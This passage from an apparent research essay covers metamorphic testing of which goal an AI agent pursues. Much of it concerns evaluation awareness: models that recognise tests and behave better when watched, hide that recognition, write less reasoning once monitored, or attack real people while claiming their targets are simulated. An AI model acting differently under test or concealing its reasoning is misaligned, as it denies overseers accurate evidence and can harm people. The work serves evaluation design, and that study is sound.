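Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on each mutant, and counted a detection if at least two runs differed from the original agent's usual behaviour. An unaltered agent can meet this threshold by chance. If it departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs, each test will flag it about 10% of the time, and at least one of ten independent tests will flag it 67% of the time. A tester can measure how often this happens by including a few unaltered copies of the agent among the mutants and counting how many the tests flag.

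## Judging what a pass or a violation shows

Zheng and colleagues note that a violated relation may need further analysis, and with agents it nearly always does. An agent that pursues the goal will sometimes break a relation because the edit went wrong or the task was too hard, and an agent that pursues something else will sometimes satisfy one. The weight of a result depends on how likely it was under each explanation:

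odds of rival against goal, after = odds before × P(result | rival) / P(result | goal-seeker).

If a rival agent would violate a relation in 90% of tests and a goal-seeker would in 45%, a violation only doubles the odds in favour of the rival. If the tester can cut the goal-seeker's rate to 5% by ruling out other causes, a violation multiplies those odds by 18.

### Working through a violation

Suppose a language model moves around the 5-by-5 grid by reading a text map. It reaches the goal in 96 of 100 source runs. The tester then moves only the goal, to column 3, row 5. The model now reaches the goal in 55 of 100 runs, and in the other 45 it stops at the old goal square, where the lamp still is.

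| Possible cause | Extra run | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broken edit | Send a scripted goal-seeker through the edited grid | The script fails too |
| Chance | Repeat both tests with fresh runs | The gap is no larger than between two batches of source runs |
| Missing ability | Ask for the new skill by itself | The agent can't do it |
| Unclear instructions | Reword the instructions and repeat both tests | The gap closes |
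| Recognised test | Add or remove signs of a test, leaving the task alone | The gap grows or shrinks |
| Wrong goal | Make a new edit for which a named rival predicts a particular result | The agent does what the rival predicts |

The order matters because a later check can mislead a tester who has skipped an earlier one. For example, if the grid is broken, any agent will seem to lack an ability.

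An edit is broken if, for example, the tester moves the goal's symbol on the map but the simulator still ends the run at the old square. A scripted goal-seeker that reads the same map would then fail too. Passing the grid through the editing tool without changing anything can also reveal side effects of the tool, such as a shifted line of text. A script can't check reworded instructions, so people have to read a sample of them.

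A drop of 41 points (95% confidence interval about 31 to 51) is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the tester picked this edit because its drop was the largest of 20 tried, the estimate is probably too high and can be corrected only with fresh runs.

The next question is whether the model is able to reach the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so it behaves exactly like a stone that doesn't care about cheese. To check the model's ability, the tester can ask it for the goal's coordinates, then tell it to go to column 3, row 5 on a grid with no goal. If it does both reliably, it can see the goal and get there.

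The instructions may still be at fault. They might include a sample route that ends at the right-hand edge, which some runs copy. Suppose the tester replaces the sample, and success on the edited grid rises from 55 to 76 while success on the original grid stays at 96. Unclear instructions then explain about half the drop, and the tester still has to explain the other 20 points. Making the instructions clearer is a better check than making them firmer because, as in the shutdown experiments, a firmer instruction might override a competing goal without removing it.

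A text grid looks like a test whether or not the goal has moved, so recognizing a test is unlikely to explain why the agent behaved differently in the two versions. That explanation would be more plausible if the edit had made the scene look more artificial. The interpretation of a pass depends on how artificial both versions look.

The remaining failed runs are consistent with a model that sometimes follows the lamp or one that sometimes heads for the square opposite its start. Moving the lamp to column 1, row 5 distinguishes these explanations. If the model then ends at the lamp in about a fifth of runs, the lamp explains the rest of the drop, and the hypothesis that the model always seeks the goal is false.

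### What a pass leaves open

With the same rates as before, a goal-seeker passes 95% of the time and the rival 10%, so a pass multiplies the odds that the agent has the goal by 9.5. If the edit only recolours the edge of the grid, the rival passes as often as the goal-seeker, so even a hundred passes don't change the odds.

An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal can therefore pass many tests. For example, rewording the promise or renaming the supervisor would probably not have exposed the o3 copy that kept it because of what Højmark and colleagues had taught the model about the grader. *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety evidence that regulators ask for, argues that behavioural tests are weakest at detecting hidden objectives, which is where governance texts rely on them most.

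Two goals may also lead to the same behavior on every edit the tester tried. Testing layouts drawn at random from the range in the hypothesis limits how often the behavior is likely to differ. If the agent would fail on 5% of layouts, it would pass 59 random ones with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05, so 59 passes make a failure rate above 5% unlikely. But an agent that behaves differently on one layout in a thousand would pass all 59 about 94% of the time. If the agent could do serious damage only on such a rare layout, the tester has to think of it and build it deliberately.

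### Agents trained on the relations

An agent may also pass because it was trained on the tests. Suppose developers retrain the always-right agent on the original four-move grid and on the same grid after one, two and three quarter turns. Going right now works on only one of the four grids, so the agent has to learn something else. It could learn to head for the square opposite the start, which works on all four grids because turning the whole layout keeps the goal opposite the start. The agent would then pass every rotation test but could still miss the goal when only the goal is moved. Some neural networks have such symmetries built into their design, so they pass the rotation test whatever goal they have learned.

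Practice on change relations is less of a problem, since it can teach the agent the goal itself, as randomly placed coins seem to have done in CoinRun. But the agent could instead memorise a route for each goal position, so the tester still needs a kind of edit the agent has not practised, such as an added wall.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns in general terms that agents or training pipelines may overfit to known tests, but does not measure this. It recommends hidden test sets and tasks that change over time. Work by Deckenbach and colleagues is somewhat more relevant. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models may act more safely if training has taught them about evaluations, even when they never mention being evaluated. However, this concerns knowledge of tests rather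 than practice on metamorphic relations.

A researcher could measure the effect of practice directly by training one group of agents on ordinary environments and another on environments edited as the relations require. Both groups would then be tested on the edits used in training and on a kind of edit new to both. If the second group scored 40 points higher than the first on the trained edits but only 5 points higher on the new kind, most of its advantage would come from practice on those particular edits.

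### When the agent recognises the test

For current language models, the main threat to any inference about goals is that the model may know it is in a test. Suppose the rival agent recognises the test in a share r of runs and then behaves exactly as a goal-seeker would. Its chance of passing rises from 0.10 to

0.95r + 0.10(1 − r).

| Share of runs in which the rival recognises the test and plays along | Weight of a pass, in favour of the goal | Weight of a violation, in favour of the rival |
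|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

Recognition makes a pass nearly worthless well before it does the same to a violation.

Measured rates of recognition vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in December that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs of one AISI test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

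At the other extreme, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how models respond to cues about preferences, found that 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as an evaluation in less than 5% of cases under every condition. A tester has to measure this rate in their own test instead of relying on either study's figure.

The 96% also can't stand in for r, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave as usual. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to r. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35%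 for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that these figures don't show in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

A model's unprompted mentions of being tested are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. Donnelly's team cites an AISI comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A tester who relied on those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

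Reading the model's internal activity doesn't yet solve this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models it examined, but this only shows that the models' activity contains the information. For a better standard of comparison, Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activity before it appeared, using ten probes and two other families of methods, but none did so reliably.

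The symbol also has gaps in coverage. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, but in only 0.2% of runs in a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. The training probably hadn't carried over to that kind of task. A very realistic test could also explain the low rate, but the rate rose only to 0.4% when the researchers told the model outright that it was in an evaluation.

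### Changing the signs of a test and nothing else

A tester can treat test recognition as another invariance relation, in which adding a sign that the scene is a test should not change how an agent pursues its goal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) applied this to a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. One version of the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This statement cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

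This is a large effect from one sentence, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used the cue that had looked most telling in an earlier experiment. The sentence may also have worked partly by hinting that someone would disapprove of shortcuts. Still, the result shows how an edit could mislead a tester. If some other change to this prompt accidentally revealed that the scene was staged, Fable 5.2's cheating might fall by 27 points for a reason unrelated to what the tester meant to test.

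*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared how four models respond to being tested and to being monitored, by attaching different notes to otherwise identical prompts in six languages. On harmful prompts, a note announcing a formal safety evaluation moved the behaviour score by 13.8 relative to a deployment note. A note that responses were logged to improve the service moved it by only 2.5. On benign prompts, the shifts were 3.9 and 0.4. The models evidently reacted to more than the idea that someone might read their answers.

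*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) added explicit evaluation cues to its tests of agents. The effects differed between models, with no large common response, though the paper rightly notes that this does not establish equivalence. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and other work in which similar interventions had at most a small effect on open models. It is therefore sensible to run both the source test and the follow-up test with and without the cue. If the edit changes behaviour by about the same amount either way, recognition of the evaluation is a poor explanation for the change.

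A model's belief that it is in a test does not excuse a violation. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated.

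An agent can also sincerely but wrongly believe that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after the test instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real can do harm when it makes this mistake.

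### Making the scene more realistic

Hiding the signs of a test is harder than adding them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) rewrote the system prompt for 35 open models and measured how well they could still recognize evaluations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest drop was 0.10. Removing a stiff format or a familiar multiple-choice layout may also help less with larger models, which rely less on format and more on context, judging by the title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026).

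*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make tests more realistic in Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario for another and writes the replies of its simulated tools. The inventing model drafts four versions of each action. A copy of the tested model criticises them and, after two rounds of revision, picks the one that looks most like real use. To measure realism, the researchers asked another copy whether a test transcript or a real one was more realistic, a comparison in which a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time.

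| Tested model | Ordinary test wins | Revised test wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

For coding tasks, the team also ran the models inside software that real users have, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but none of the other four models got above 3%. Suspicious tasks could be part of the problem, so the researchers also started tests with the first message of 50 real coding sessions. With the task fixed this way, the best single method still won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

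Making the tests more realistic also changed what they measured. GPT-5.5's score for staying on the intended subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In the ordinary tests, it had sometimes taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, but the revised scenes no longer contained the pressures that had provoked them. This is a particular danger for metamorphic testing, because if the tester improves the source scene and the follow-up scene separately, they will differ in many ways besides the edit. It is safer to make one realistic scene, apply the edit to a copy, and check that a model rates both versions as equally realistic.

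Recorded sessions are a promising place to start. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two methods that use them. One replays real agent sessions and adds a test at the end. The other has a new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed, and it produced rates of test awareness close to those in ordinary use. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin (2026) draw on experience with malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects analysis. They recommend testing an agent in several software set-ups, reporting the worst result rather than the average, and testing again at unpredictable times after release.

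### A checklist for published claims

A reader can put the following questions to any paper that claims to have shown what an agent is pursuing.

| Subject | What to look for | What weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A named outcome, a range of environments and the abilities the agent needs, all fixed before the follow-up tests | The researchers narrowed the goal after seeing a failure |
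| Rivals | Specific alternatives, each with a different predicted result for at least one edit | The only alternative is random behaviour |
| Edits | Some that should leave behaviour alone and some that should change it, with a check that each did only what the researchers intended | All the edits are rewordings or rotations, or the agent practised them in training |
| Sample size | Repeated source runs, and a margin chosen in advance for any claim of "no effect" | A non-significant difference counts as a pass |
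| Defective agents | Capable agents with a known wrong goal, which the tests catch, and unaltered copies, which they leave alone | The defective agents are simply broken |
| Realism | A measured rate of test recognition for both versions of the scene, and runs with and without an explicit cue | The only evidence is that the model never mentioned a test |
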